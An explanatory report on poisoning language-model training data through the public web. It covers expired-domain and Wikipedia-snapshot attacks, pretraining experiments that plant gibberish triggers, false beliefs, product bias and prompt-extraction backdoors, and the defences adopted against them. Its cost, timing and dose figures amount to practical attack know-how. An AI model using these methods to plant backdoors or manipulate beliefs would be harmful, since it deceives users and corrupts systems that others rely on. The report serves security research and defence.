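# Denial-of-service and belief-manipulation attacks on language models through text planted on the public web

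## How text on the web becomes part of a language model

A language model is a program that continues text by assigning a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, picking one, and repeating. Developers set those probabilities by training the model on trillions of words, mostly from public web pages, which is too much text for anyone to check by hand. In data poisoning, someone exploits this by placing text in the training data to change how the model behaves.

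This report covers two kinds of poisoning. In a denial-of-service attack, planted text makes a model produce useless output when its input contains a chosen phrase, or makes the model worse in general. In belief manipulation, planted text makes a model assert a false claim, or favour one product, company or state, for everyone who asks. "Denial of service" also refers to overloading a server with requests and to sending a model an input that forces endless output, but neither of these changes what a model has learned.

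Anyone with a blog can publish text for either purpose. The steps between publication and the finished chatbot determine whether that text reaches the model and whether it still has any effect on the chatbot.

### From web page to training text

The first program to fetch a blog post about the world's longest rivers may belong to Common Crawl, a non-profit that has published copies of the web since 2007 and now releases a new one about every month. Common Crawl counts 2.16 billion pages in its October 2026 release. No single crawl covers the whole web, but a post that stays online for a year has about a dozen chances of being captured. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that 0.7 billion of the August crawl's 2.14 billion pages came from addresses that no earlier crawl had visited.

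The largest developers use this archive and also run their own crawlers. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists text from Common Crawl and pages collected by the company's crawler, GPTBot. It puts the text in the training data at more than 10 trillion tokens. A token is the unit in which a model handles text, typically a word or part of a word. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) gives the same size range for Claude Opus 5, which also draws on Common Crawl and Anthropic's crawler, ClaudeBot.

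Neither company publishes counts for each step of its processing. The Allen Institute for AI does, for an open model family whose training data anyone can download. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) started from 104 Common Crawl releases and reported how much text each step removed.

| Step in the Olmo 3 pipeline | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Captures up to December 2024 | 252.6 billion |
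| After rule-based filters | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| After selection by topic and quality | 3.15 billion |

About one document in 80 contributed any text to the final mix. The river post's chances are better than that, because many of the discarded documents were duplicate captures of pages that were kept in another copy.

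Text extraction comes before any of this filtering. A crawler saves a page as HTML, the code behind it, in which the article sits among menus, cookie notices and footers. Extraction software tries to keep the article and drop the rest. The choice of software affects how well the trained model performs. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) found in *The FineWeb Datasets* that Common Crawl's ready-made text files kept too much menu text, and that models trained on a cleaner extraction scored higher.

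The rule-based filters then remove pages from blocked addresses, pages that are too short or too long, pages full of symbols or internal repetition, pages with common spam phrases, and, for Olmo 3, pages that are not in English. These rules concern the form of a text and don't check whether its claims are true. They may therefore remove a page of random characters, but they won't remove a well-written page for giving the wrong length for the Nile.

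Deduplication comes next. A program can easily find exact copies by reducing each document to a short numerical fingerprint and comparing fingerprints. A method called MinHash finds near-copies. In the version that Penedo and colleagues used, a program cuts each document into overlapping runs of five words, turns every run into a number with a scrambling function, and keeps the smallest number. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals *s*, the fraction of their distinct five-word runs that appear in both. The program repeats this with 112 different functions, sorts the results into 14 groups of eight, and treats two documents as duplicates if all eight numbers match in any one group. The probability of this is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, or about 77% when *s* is 0.75.

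An attacker gains very little by pasting one text unchanged onto a thousand sites if the pipeline, like Olmo 3's, removes duplicates across all crawls. FineWeb deduplicates each crawl separately because this produced better models, so a page that stayed online for years can appear in that dataset once per crawl.

The last selection is by quality. Ettinger and colleagues trained a small classifier to prefer text that resembles good answers and clear explanations, sorted the pages into 24 topics with 20 quality tiers each, and sampled the better tiers more heavily, in some cases repeating them. Other developers filter more strictly. Su, Kong and colleagues (2025), at Nvidia, note that such classifiers were used to discard 90% of the data for two well-known datasets. Their own alternative includes having a model rephrase pages, in which case the training text no longer has the published wording.

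### Pretraining and post-training

If the river post has not been removed, it goes into pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The training software gives the model the opening words of a passage, compares the model's probabilities for the next token with the token that follows, and adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to make that token slightly more likely. It repeats this for each token in the passage. Olmo 3 was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in this way, then went through two shorter stages on selected data. The post remains in the model as a very large number of very small adjustments, mixed with those from billions of other pages, rather than as a stored file.

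A pretrained model can continue text but is a poor assistant. Post-training makes it a better assistant, using far less data, chosen far more carefully. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on example conversations with good answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it trains on pairs of answers, one better and one worse, and shifts its probabilities towards the better one. Olmo 3 was then trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that score well, for instance because a program can confirm that they are correct. Commercial models follow the same outline; Anthropic describes "substantial post-training" for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

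Pretraining is the natural target for an attacker who plants text on the public web. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out that developers often check post-training data by hand, which nobody can do for trillions of tokens of web text. But users interact with the model only after post-training, which could undo the effects of the planted text, so an attack that works on a pretrained model may not work on the finished chatbot.

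### Measuring the dose

Researchers express the amount of planted text in two ways. The poisoning rate is the share of training tokens that the attacker wrote. The poison count is the absolute number of attacker-written documents in the training data. To get from one to the other:

poison count = poisoning rate × total tokens ÷ tokens per planted document

Olmo 3's pool of web text holds 8.14 trillion tokens in 9.67 billion pages, or about 840 tokens a page. Zhang and colleagues used a poisoning rate of 0.1% in most of their experiments. At that rate, a dataset of one trillion tokens would contain one billion planted tokens, or about 1.2 million pages of average length.

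Planted text can be measured as a share of the training text or as a number of documents, and the choice implies an assumption about how hard the attack is. Developers train larger models on more text, so an attacker would have to write more for each new generation if success depends on the share, but not if it depends on the number of documents. The second possibility became serious in 2025, when Anthropic and two British institutes reported that 250 documents were enough to make models of every size they tested produce gibberish. For the largest model, those documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

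### A phrase that yields gibberish

An attacker could invent a phrase that occurs nowhere else on the web and publish pages on which random characters follow it. A model pretrained on those pages would learn to continue the phrase with random characters, by the same process that teaches it to continue "the longest river in" with the name of a place. The phrase is called a trigger, and a planted behaviour that appears only when the trigger is present is called a backdoor. The finished chatbot would answer a request for a bread recipe normally, but would respond with random characters if the request contained the phrase.

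Developers test a model before release by giving it thousands of questions. None of these questions contains the trigger, so the model answers them all normally. Zhang and colleagues warn that standard tests and benchmarks may therefore miss the backdoor. Developers can't realistically find the trigger by guessing either, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ possible three-token phrases.

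Ordinary users won't type the trigger phrase, but a chatbot can also read it on a web page. Zhang and colleagues and Anthropic both describe a publisher who puts the phrase on a site to make a chatbot break down when it fetches the page to answer a question, so that it cannot reuse the content.

Researchers use perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model, to decide whether an output is gibberish. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to each token. For a text of *n* tokens, that mean is the *n*th root of the product of the probabilities. If three tokens had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64, its cube root is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was about as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If the probabilities were 1/100, 1/1,000 and 1/10,000, the perplexity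 is 1,000. Zhang and colleagues had a separate model score each response and counted anything above 100 as gibberish, which means that the geometric mean of its token probabilities was below 1%.

Some developers also discard web pages with high perplexity, which may remove pages of planted gibberish. This filter does not catch fluent false statements, such as "The Yangtze is longer than the Nile", because their wording is predictable.

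### A false belief for every user

That sentence about the Yangtze is one of Zhang and colleagues' examples of belief manipulation. The attacker publishes many short exchanges in which someone asks which of the two rivers is longer and the answer is always the Yangtze. The attack has no trigger, so if it works, different users who ask the model this question get the same wrong answer without doing anything unusual.

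This makes the attack easier to find, because a tester only has to ask the right question. That question is hard to guess because a person could lie about so many things, but users will ask about rivers every day, and some of them will know the answer. Planted product preferences are harder to catch. If a chatbot recommends HP printers over Epson printers, there is no agreed fact to check the recommendation against, and one reply isn't enough to show manipulation. A tester would need many replies, and ideally a version of the model without the planted text for comparison.

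Many other pages give the correct lengths of the two rivers, and training on each of them shifts the model's probabilities away from the attacker's false claim. An invented trigger appears on no other page, so no other training text counteracts the planted text. This is one plausible reason to expect a backdoor to need less planted text than a false belief about a well-covered subject.

### Learned in training or fetched a moment ago

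Web text can also reach a chatbot through retrieval, in which software runs a search while the model is answering and copies text from the pages it finds into the model's input. Retrieval doesn't change the model's weights. If the owner takes down a false page, its influence through retrieval ends when the search system drops it, but anything the model learned from the page in training stays until the developer trains the model further or replaces it.

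Developers use different crawlers for the two routes. OpenAI runs GPTBot to collect possible training data, OAI-SearchBot for its search results, and ChatGPT-User to visit pages in response to a user's question. Anthropic divides the work in the same way among ClaudeBot, Claude-SearchBot and Claude-User. However, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both training and search where a site allows both, so one planted page can reach the same user through the model's training data and again through search results.

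Suppose a chatbot replies that the Yangtze is longer. It may have learned this from planted pages during training, fetched a planted page just before answering, or made the mistake unaided, as language models often do. The reply can be word for word the same in each case. A link under the answer shows that the chatbot retrieved a page, but not what the model would have written without it.

Turning search off is a better test. If the false answer persists, the model did not need retrieval to produce it, although the answer could still be an ordinary error. The date a hoax first appeared can also help identify its source. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page for developers gives 30 April 2026 as the end of the model's knowledge, so if the model repeats a hoax that first appeared in November, retrieval is almost certainly responsible. The source is less certain for a hoax from June, because OpenAI's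 training summary mentions data collected as late as 6 August. Researchers can search the training data of an open model such as Olmo 3 for the claim, but outsiders cannot do this for the chatbots that most people use.

### What the attacker can do

The attacker throughout is someone who can publish text but cannot see or change the developer's systems. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who can use the web as any visitor or site owner does and try out filtering tools that developers have made public. This attacker cannot access the developer's code, training data or weights, and cannot choose which pages a crawler collects.

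Zhang and colleagues assume a stronger attacker, whose planted documents are already in the training data, at random positions and up to a fixed share. This attacker still knows nothing about the model's design and has no control over post-training. Their experiments can therefore show how planted text affects a model once it is in the training data, but not how likely it is to get there. That likelihood is the inclusion probability, the chance that a planted text gets through crawling, extraction and filtering. Graf and colleagues put it at well under 1% for text planted in comment sections.

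The attacker also has to act early and without feedback. Olmo 3's web data ended in December 2024 and the models came out late in 2025, so anyone planting text for them would have waited most of a year to learn whether it had worked.

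## Editing Wikipedia and buying expired domains: the 2023 study

Someone who publishes a poisoned blog post can't be sure that a crawler will collect it. Most earlier research on data poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the training data, and studied the effects. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways for an outsider to change a large dataset without guessing which pages a crawler would visit. One exploits datasets that consist of a list of web addresses, and the other exploits the copies of its content that Wikipedia regularly publishes.

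### Buying the addresses behind a dataset

LAION-5B is a list of web addresses and captions for five billion images. The images would fill several hundred terabytes, and republishing them raises copyright and privacy problems, so the publisher released only the list. To train on the images, people run a program that visits each address and saves whatever is there at the time.

The content at a web address may have changed since the dataset's publisher saw it. Carlini and colleagues use the term "split-view poisoning" for an attack that exploits this, because the publisher and a later user see different content at the same address. An attacker can do this cheaply by buying expired domains. Domain names are leased for limited periods, and if an owner stops paying, anyone can register the name and put new files at the old addresses.

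The study covered ten datasets. PubFig, FaceScrub and VGG Face contain labelled photographs of faces, mostly celebrities. The other seven contain images paired with captions from web pages: Conceptual Captions (CC3M), Conceptual 12M, COYO-700M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. Carlini and colleagues used two data centres to look up every domain in these datasets, in May and again in August 2022, and counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found no record of it. They then checked which expired domains were for sale and ranked those by images per dollar.

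| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Share for sale for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 3.70% | at least 0.17% |
| CC3M | 2018 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |

At July 2023 prices, $60 a year was enough to control 0.01% of any of the ten datasets, which for LAION-400M is about 40,000 images. Older lists generally contain more dead domains, but COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and $1,000 would already have bought control of 0.1% of it on the day of its release.

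The attacker controls only the images, because the captions are part of the published list. To test whether this is enough, Carlini and colleagues trained an image-recognition model on their own altered copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten objects, such as an apple, they took 1,000 images whose captions mentioned the object and replaced them with one unrelated picture. Each set of 1,000 was 0.00025% of the dataset. The model labeled the unrelated picture as the object in 60% of cases. In a similar test, they made the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion flag harmless pictures as unsafe in 90% of cases.

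This kind of attack affects only people who download the images after the attacker buys the domain. To count these downloads, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests for a year, answering each one with an error message. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's addresses on their domains and if those addresses made up at least half of its requests there. More than 800 downloads met this test. The researchers also searched CC3M and LAION-400M for signs that someone had already carried out the attack, and found none. The one suspicious domain in CC3M belonged to a domain dealer whose server answered every image request with an advertisement.

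All of this concerns images. Common Crawl stores the text of each page as its crawler found it, so someone who later buys the domain cannot change the stored copy and can only try to get new text into future crawls. The $60 figure is therefore a poor guide to the cost of poisoning a language model that trains only on text, and is more relevant to models that also train on images.

### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

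Editing Wikipedia is a more direct way to plant text in a language model's training data. Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model from Google, and 1.5% of the Pile, a later and much larger dataset. Anyone can edit most articles, but other editors often undo vandalism within minutes, so a badly timed edit will probably disappear before anyone trains on it.

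Wikipedia forbids crawling its live site and instead publishes complete copies, called snapshots. At the time of the study, it started a new snapshot of the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. If the copying program reaches an article while a false edit is in place, the edit stays in that snapshot permanently, even if an editor removes it from the site a minute later. Carlini and colleagues call an attack that exploits this "frontrunning".

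To time the edit, the attacker has to know when the snapshot program will reach the article. Each snapshot took nearly a day, but several copies of the program ran in parallel, and each worked through its block of articles in a fixed order at almost the same pace every time. If the program reached an article five hours into one snapshot, it would reach that article about five hours into the next.

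Wikipedia does not publish when it copies each article into a snapshot. The researchers estimated this time from the edit history, since an article must have been copied after the last edit included in the snapshot and before the first edit left out. They narrowed the range using the articles copied just before and after it. Their estimates for past snapshots were off by at most 27 minutes on average, and predicting the next snapshot added an error of up to about 30 minutes in most cases. An attacker could therefore place an edit within about an hour of the copying time.

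The researchers next estimated how long a bad edit would last. They considered it unethical to vandalise Wikipedia for a test, so they went through 18 months of real edits and identified reversions by the words editors use in their comments. About 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit.

The 6.5% estimate combines these measurements:

share captured = average over all articles of *S* × *T*

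Here *S* is the probability that nobody reverts the edit before the program copies the article. *T* is 1 if the edit comes before the copying and 0 if it comes too late. An earlier edit is less likely to miss the snapshot, but editors have more time to revert it. The best of the many timings the researchers tried gave 0.065, or 6.5%. This is far below 32% partly because they resolved uncertainty about the copying time against the attacker. They used the earliest plausible time to decide whether an edit was too late, and the latest plausible time to decide whether it would survive.

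The 6.5% figure is the success rate of a single edit, averaged over all articles, though it is often quoted as the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could alter. An attacker who edited 1,000 articles could expect the snapshot to capture about 65 of the edits. Altering 6.5% of the encyclopedia would require editing every article, or more than six million edits in about a day. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that limits on editing speed and bans on internet addresses would probably prevent this. But they assumed only one attempt per article, and an attacker could repeat an edit after each reversion.

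Smaller editions are often easier to attack. Of the 35 other languages the researchers analysed, 22 had a higher success rate than English. The median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. A small edition takes less time to copy and changes less between snapshots, which makes the timing more predictable. Training data for these languages also tends to rely more on Wikipedia.

### From a share of Wikipedia to a share of the training data

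Zhang and colleagues used the 6.5% figure to argue that an attacker could realistically reach their usual poisoning rate of 0.1%. They put Wikipedia at 4.3% of the data for OLMo, the predecessor of Olmo 3:

0.065 × 0.043 ≈ 0.0028, or a little under 0.3%

This assumes the attacker replaces the whole text of each captured article. If the attacker adds one sentence to a long article, almost all of its tokens are still genuine.

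The 4.3% is also probably a mistake. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024), in *Dolma*, describe the dataset behind OLMo, and they list Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks at 4.3 *billion* tokens out of 3,059 billion. That is 0.14%. Developers sometimes repeat Wikipedia during training because they trust its quality, but they would have to include it more than 30 times to bring its share up to 4.3%. With 0.14%, the calculation becomes:

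0.065 × 0.0014 ≈ 0.00009, or about 0.009%

This is less than a tenth of the rate that Zhang and colleagues wanted to justify, but still above the lowest rate at which one of their attacks worked. Even an attacker who rewrote all of Wikipedia would control only slightly more than 0.1% of the tokens.

Graf and colleagues give a smaller figure still: Wikipedia is 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the dataset for Olmo 3. They use it to argue that comment forms across the web are a wider route into training data. Their figure is a share of documents, whereas a poisoning rate is a share of tokens, and the two can differ greatly when a source's documents are unusually long or short. The first Dolma dataset has examples of both:

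| Source in Dolma | Share of documents | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl web pages | 85.5% | 81.0% |
| Reddit posts | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| Project Gutenberg books | 0.0013% | 0.20% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.14% | 0.14% |

A book counts as one document however long it is, so the Gutenberg collection's share of tokens is about 150 times its share of documents. Reddit posts are short, so their share of tokens is a third of their share of documents. Wikipedia articles are about as long as the average document in Dolma, so Wikipedia's two shares are almost equal.

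Most of the gap between 4.3% and 0.067% comes from an apparent confusion of billions with per cent. The rest comes from the growth of the web data around Wikipedia. Dolma 3 has roughly 10 billion documents, and 0.067% of that is 6.7 million Wikipedia documents, hardly more than the 6.2 million in the first Dolma.

Wikipedia looks more useful to an attacker if an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. If 6.5% of malicious edits make it into a snapshot, getting 250 altered articles into it would take just under 4,000 edits. Editors would very likely notice so many, but to keep them out of the snapshot, they would have to revert them before the snapshot program reached those articles.

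### Defences and who adopted them

Carlini and colleagues proposed defending against split-view poisoning with cryptographic hashes, which are file fingerprints that change whenever the file does. The dataset's publisher lists each image's hash next to its address, and the download program discards any image whose hash no longer matches.

Checking the hashes stops the attack completely, but it also discards many harmless images. Websites often resize or recompress their pictures, and any such change alters the hash. Of the 3.3 million images in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files. A user who checked the hashes would lose about two-thirds of the dataset. A looser hash tolerates small changes to an image, but an attacker can design a poisoned image that passes the check.

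Six of the ten datasets adopted the proposal and now come with hashes: CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests to their domains. LAION-400M's maintainers made their hashes optional too, because many users prefer a more accurate model to a more secure one. PubFig and FaceScrub had hashes before the study, but most of the popular scripts for downloading them did not check the hashes. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

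Reviewers for the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, where the paper appeared, objected that the attack exposes no new kind of weakness because it works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked these checks. Their reply is convincing as a point about practice, and the CC3M figures help explain why publishers left the checks out.

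Frontrunning needs a different remedy, because the snapshot already contains the false edit when Wikipedia publishes it. Wikipedia could copy the articles in random order, so that an attacker can't predict when to edit. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so if copying were spread evenly over 24 hours, random order would protect about 1 − 2.5/24, or 90%, of articles from a single edit made without knowing when the article will be copied. The protection is weaker if the attacker uses many accounts to restore the edit each time it is removed.

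Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in that time. Carlini and colleagues estimate that editors revert 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the wait would cut the number that survive by a factor of five. It would also make every snapshot a day older. Neither remedy helps against an edit that looks legitimate to human reviewers. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before publication, but the paper does not report any change to the snapshots.

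Official security advice now covers both attacks. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from six security agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, describes split-view and frontrunning poisoning by name and calls them "reasonably straightforward" to carry out. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) also published the text. The agencies recommend hashes, random snapshot order and a review period before release, and they advise publishers to download their own datasets again periodically to look for changes. They repeat the $60 and $1,000 prices and warn that attackers could poison "as much as 6.5%" of Wikipedia, although the 2023 study gave that figure as a cautious estimate of the success rate, not a maximum.

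The agencies can offer much less help with general web crawls, which have no trusted original to compare hashes against and no editors to revert bad changes. They suggest trusting information only if it appears on many different sites, which would force an attacker to poison more of them. They also advise organisations that cannot vet web-crawled data not to use it until better safeguards exist. Few developers of large language models could follow that advice, since Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3.

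## Training poisoned models from scratch: the 2024 experiment

Carlini and colleagues showed that an outsider can alter a training dataset, but they did not test how the altered text would affect a chatbot. Pretraining even one language model is expensive, so most researchers who studied poisoning started from a model someone else had pretrained. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), for example, Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors by training a finished model further on a large amount of malicious data, and found that later safety training did not reliably remove them. Someone who can only publish web pages has no access to the stage of training where these backdoors were planted.

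Zhang and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University, ETH Zurich, Meta and Google DeepMind, trained models from scratch on poisoned data, turned them into chatbots using clean data, and measured how much the attacks still affected them. Their study came out in October 2024 and appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. It was the first to follow either denial of service or belief manipulation from pretraining to a finished chatbot.

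### The models

The researchers used the published code for OLMo. They kept its designs for models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and made their own versions with 604 million, 2 billion and 4 billion. They trained every model on 100 billion tokens sampled from Dolma. At their usual poisoning rate of 0.1%, 100 million of those tokens came from planted documents.

A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. The largest model got 14 and the smallest got 166, so the small models had much more training for their size. This makes it hard to say whether large models are easier or harder to poison. Zhang and colleagues saw no clear relationship between size and vulnerability to denial of service or belief manipulation, and suggest that incomplete training may be the reason.

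The researchers used only clean data for post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they trained the models to be helpful on OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations, and to be safe on the preferred replies in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of paired replies. Some preferred replies were unsafe, so the researchers removed these with an automatic classifier. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then used the same two datasets. The researchers tested each model after SFT and again after DPO, and compared it with an unpoisoned model of the same size that had gone through the same steps.

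The researchers ran the denial-of-service attack at four poisoning rates and three other attacks at one rate each, all across five model sizes, for a total of 35 poisoned models. They appear to have trained each model only once, since they planned to release 105 saved models, or 35 from each of three training stages. Without repeat runs, nobody can tell how much the results would vary by chance. That uncertainty matters for an attack with a modest effect, but hardly at all for one that works almost every time.

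### Imitation chats in the wrong format

The researchers wanted their attacks to work in conversations, so they made the planted documents look like conversations. Each had a user's message followed by the reply the attacker wanted from the assistant.

Chatbot software puts fixed labels around each message so the model can tell the user's words from its own. Developers use different sets of labels, called chat templates, and an attacker planting text today can't know which one a future model will use. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote the planted chats in the templates of five existing models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemma and Falcon) and avoided OLMo's own. OLMo's labels are special tokens rather than plain text, so an attacker could not simply type them into a web page.

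This made the test harder for the attacker and more realistic. A model that had learned to misbehave only inside Llama 2's labels would be harmless in practice, because its users' messages would never have those labels. For the attack to succeed, the model had to learn a link between the trigger and gibberish, or between HP and better printers, that carried over to a format the planted text didn't use.

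A pretrained model does not yet hold conversations properly, so the researchers could not easily score most of the attacks before post-training and give examples instead. In one, they used Llama 2's format to ask a poisoned 7-billion-parameter model whether Epson printers suited high-volume printing better than HP printers. The model recommended HP, citing print quality and ink, although this question was not in the planted text. Without scores for this stage, the researchers could measure how much of each effect remained after SFT but not how much SFT had removed.

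### Gibberish after the trigger

In the planted documents for the denial-of-service attack, the user's message was the trigger and the assistant's reply was a string of random characters. The researchers generated a new string for every document. The model could have memorised a single repeated string, but when the strings all differed, no particular character was a good guess for what came next. The model therefore did best in training by spreading probability over a very large number of tokens. A model that has learned to do this after the trigger will produce new gibberish each time the trigger appears.

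Zhang and colleagues tested the models on instructions from Unnatural Instructions, a public collection of tasks, with the trigger added at the end. They scored the replies with Llama 3 8B Instruct and counted those with a perplexity above 100 as gibberish. Depending on the model, up to 100% of replies to prompts with the trigger were gibberish, even after both SFT and DPO. One task briefly described a situation and asked whether the person in it was happy, sad or confused, and the poisoned 7-billion-parameter chatbot replied with random letters, symbols and control codes. The researchers also gave the unpoisoned models the same prompts, trigger included, to rule out the possibility that an odd phrase would confuse any model.

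Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced gibberish no more often than the clean ones. Zhang and colleagues also ran eight standard benchmarks, covering science questions, common sense and reading, and found no significant difference between poisoned and clean models.

The backdoor probably survived because the post-training data did not contain the trigger. SFT and DPO adjust a model using the conversations in their datasets, and none of these showed a sensible reply to a message containing the trigger. The training improved the model's replies to ordinary messages but probably did little to change its response to the trigger.

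### How little planted text was enough

The researchers then repeated the denial-of-service attack with less planted text. They chose this attack because it was the strongest of the four and each further test meant pretraining more models. In their dataset of 100 billion tokens, the lowest rate that clearly worked comes to:

0.001% × 100,000,000,000 = 1,000,000 tokens

| Poisoning rate | Planted tokens | Effect after SFT and DPO |
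|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 million | Gibberish on up to 100% of prompts with the trigger |
| 0.01% | 10 million | Similar to 0.1% at every model size |
| 0.001% | 1 million | Clearly effective |
| 0.0001% | 100,000 | Not clearly effective |

Cutting the planted text by a factor of ten made almost no difference, and cutting it by a factor of a hundred still left a working backdoor. If each of these short chats takes about 200 tokens, a million tokens is about 5,000 chats. One person with a script could generate that many in minutes, though getting them into a training dataset is a separate problem.

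The researchers tested no poisoning rates between 0.0001% and 0.001%, so the lowest successful rate is known only to lie somewhere in that range. The result applies only to a dataset of 100 billion tokens. Because every model trained on that amount of data, the experiment could not show whether success depends on the poisoning rate or on the number of planted documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, that the success of this attack depends on the number of documents.

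### Favoured products and false facts

For belief manipulation, the researchers chose 50 pairs of competing products or companies, such as Netflix and Amazon Prime Video, Fitbit and Garmin, and Pfizer and Moderna, and picked which side of each pair to favour at random. They also chose 50 factual comparisons and always favoured the wrong answer, for example that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest, that a hippopotamus is heavier than an elephant, or that Napoleon was born before Julius Caesar.

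The researchers then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write 50 questions for each pair and two answers to every question, one favouring each side. For Citroen and Renault, one question was which brand had the better roadside assistance programmes. The researchers put 40 questions from each pair in the planted text, always with the answer the attacker wanted, and kept the other ten for testing.

The held-back questions test whether a model learned more than the planted sentences. Memorising one sentence about Citroen's roadside assistance would not by itself make a model prefer Citroen when the question is about something else, so a model that does has picked up a general preference. However, every question named both sides of a pair that the researchers had poisoned. The study did not test questions that name no brand, although many people ask a chatbot simply which printer to buy.

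To score a model, the researchers gave it a held-back question and calculated the probability of each of GPT-4o's two answers. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given the question and the tokens before it:

P(answer) = P(token 1) × P(token 2) × … × P(last token)

Two such answers might be "HP makes more ink-efficient printers than Epson" and the same sentence with the names swapped. Because they use the same words, the difference in the probabilities the model gives them comes mainly from the order of the brand names. The attack succeeded on a question if the model gave the attacker's answer the higher probability. The researchers calculated the percentage of questions on which the attack succeeded and subtracted the percentage for the unpoisoned model of the same size.

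This difference was positive for both products and facts after SFT and DPO. Zhang and colleagues show its size only in bar charts that end at 25 percentage points, so the planted text changed the preferred answer in at most about a quarter of cases overall. For products, a clean model should favour the attacker's side about half the time, because the researchers chose that side at random, so a shift of 20 points would take it from 50% to 70%. That is a real bias, but it is far short of always recommending the attacker's product and much weaker than the effect of the gibberish attack, which succeeded almost every time.

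In the study, an attack counts as persistent if it has any measurable effect after SFT and DPO. The three of four attacks that persisted at a 0.1% poisoning rate therefore include one that worked nearly every time and another that changed a minority of preferences.

### Texas, California and what a probability shows

In one example from the study, the researchers asked the poisoned 7-billion-parameter chatbot, after SFT and DPO, whether Texas has a greater area than California. It replied that Texas is slightly smaller, at 121,500 square miles to California's 126,500. Texas actually covers about 268,600 square miles and California about 163,700. The chatbot also falsely said that Texas has a higher population density than California.

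A reader who doesn't know the states' areas could easily believe this reply, because it is direct and fluent and gives precise figures that agree with the false claim. But the researchers selected this one reply, and they do not show an unpoisoned model's answer to the same question. A small, partly trained model might get the areas of two states wrong even without poisoning.

The percentages in the charts are based on the probabilities the models assigned to responses written by GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues describe them as an increase in model responses that favour the attacker's choice, which is a little misleading because the models didn't write the responses. The percentages do have the advantage of covering many questions and including a clean model for comparison.

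Suppose a clean model gives the pro-Epson answer a probability of 3% and the pro-HP answer 2%, and a poisoned model gives them 2% and 3%. (Real probabilities for whole sentences would be far smaller.) The researchers would count this as a success. But both models would write some other reply 95% of the time, perhaps that the two brands are equally good or that it depends on the printer, so someone using the poisoned model might never notice a difference.

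The measure can also miss a large effect. If the planted text raised the pro-HP answer from 0.1% to 2.9% while the pro-Epson answer stayed at 3%, the pro-HP answer would be 29 times as likely, but the score would not change. A better test would have each model write many replies to each question and count how many repeated the planted claim. Without such a test, the charts are good evidence that planted text can affect a finished chatbot, but weaker evidence that users would receive false answers.

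The trace may also be less durable than it looks here, because Graf and colleagues later found that SFT removed most of a similar preference in their larger models.

### The other two attacks

The study also included two backdoors with other aims. In context extraction, the trigger makes a chatbot repeat the text it has been given, which may include a company's private instructions. This backdoor persisted through post-training, and in the models with more than 1 billion parameters it revealed more text than a handwritten request to an unpoisoned model did. In jailbreaking, the trigger was meant to make a chatbot comply with harmful requests, but this backdoor did not persist.

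In the conference version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues report that the jailbreaking attack failed because the models could not reliably produce the harmful replies even before safety training, so SFT and DPO had no working backdoor to remove. With the trigger present, the models often produced incoherent text instead. Complying with a harmful request takes a coherent answer to a new question, which is much harder to learn from a small amount of planted text than emitting random characters. Their 2024 preprint had taken the failure as evidence that safety training removes backdoors, an explanation they have since withdrawn.

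### Who might use these attacks, and who would be harmed

Zhang and colleagues present the gibberish trigger as a way for publishers to protect their copyright. A newspaper that put the trigger phrase on its pages would be targeting the AI company, but the person who asked the model a question would get the random characters.

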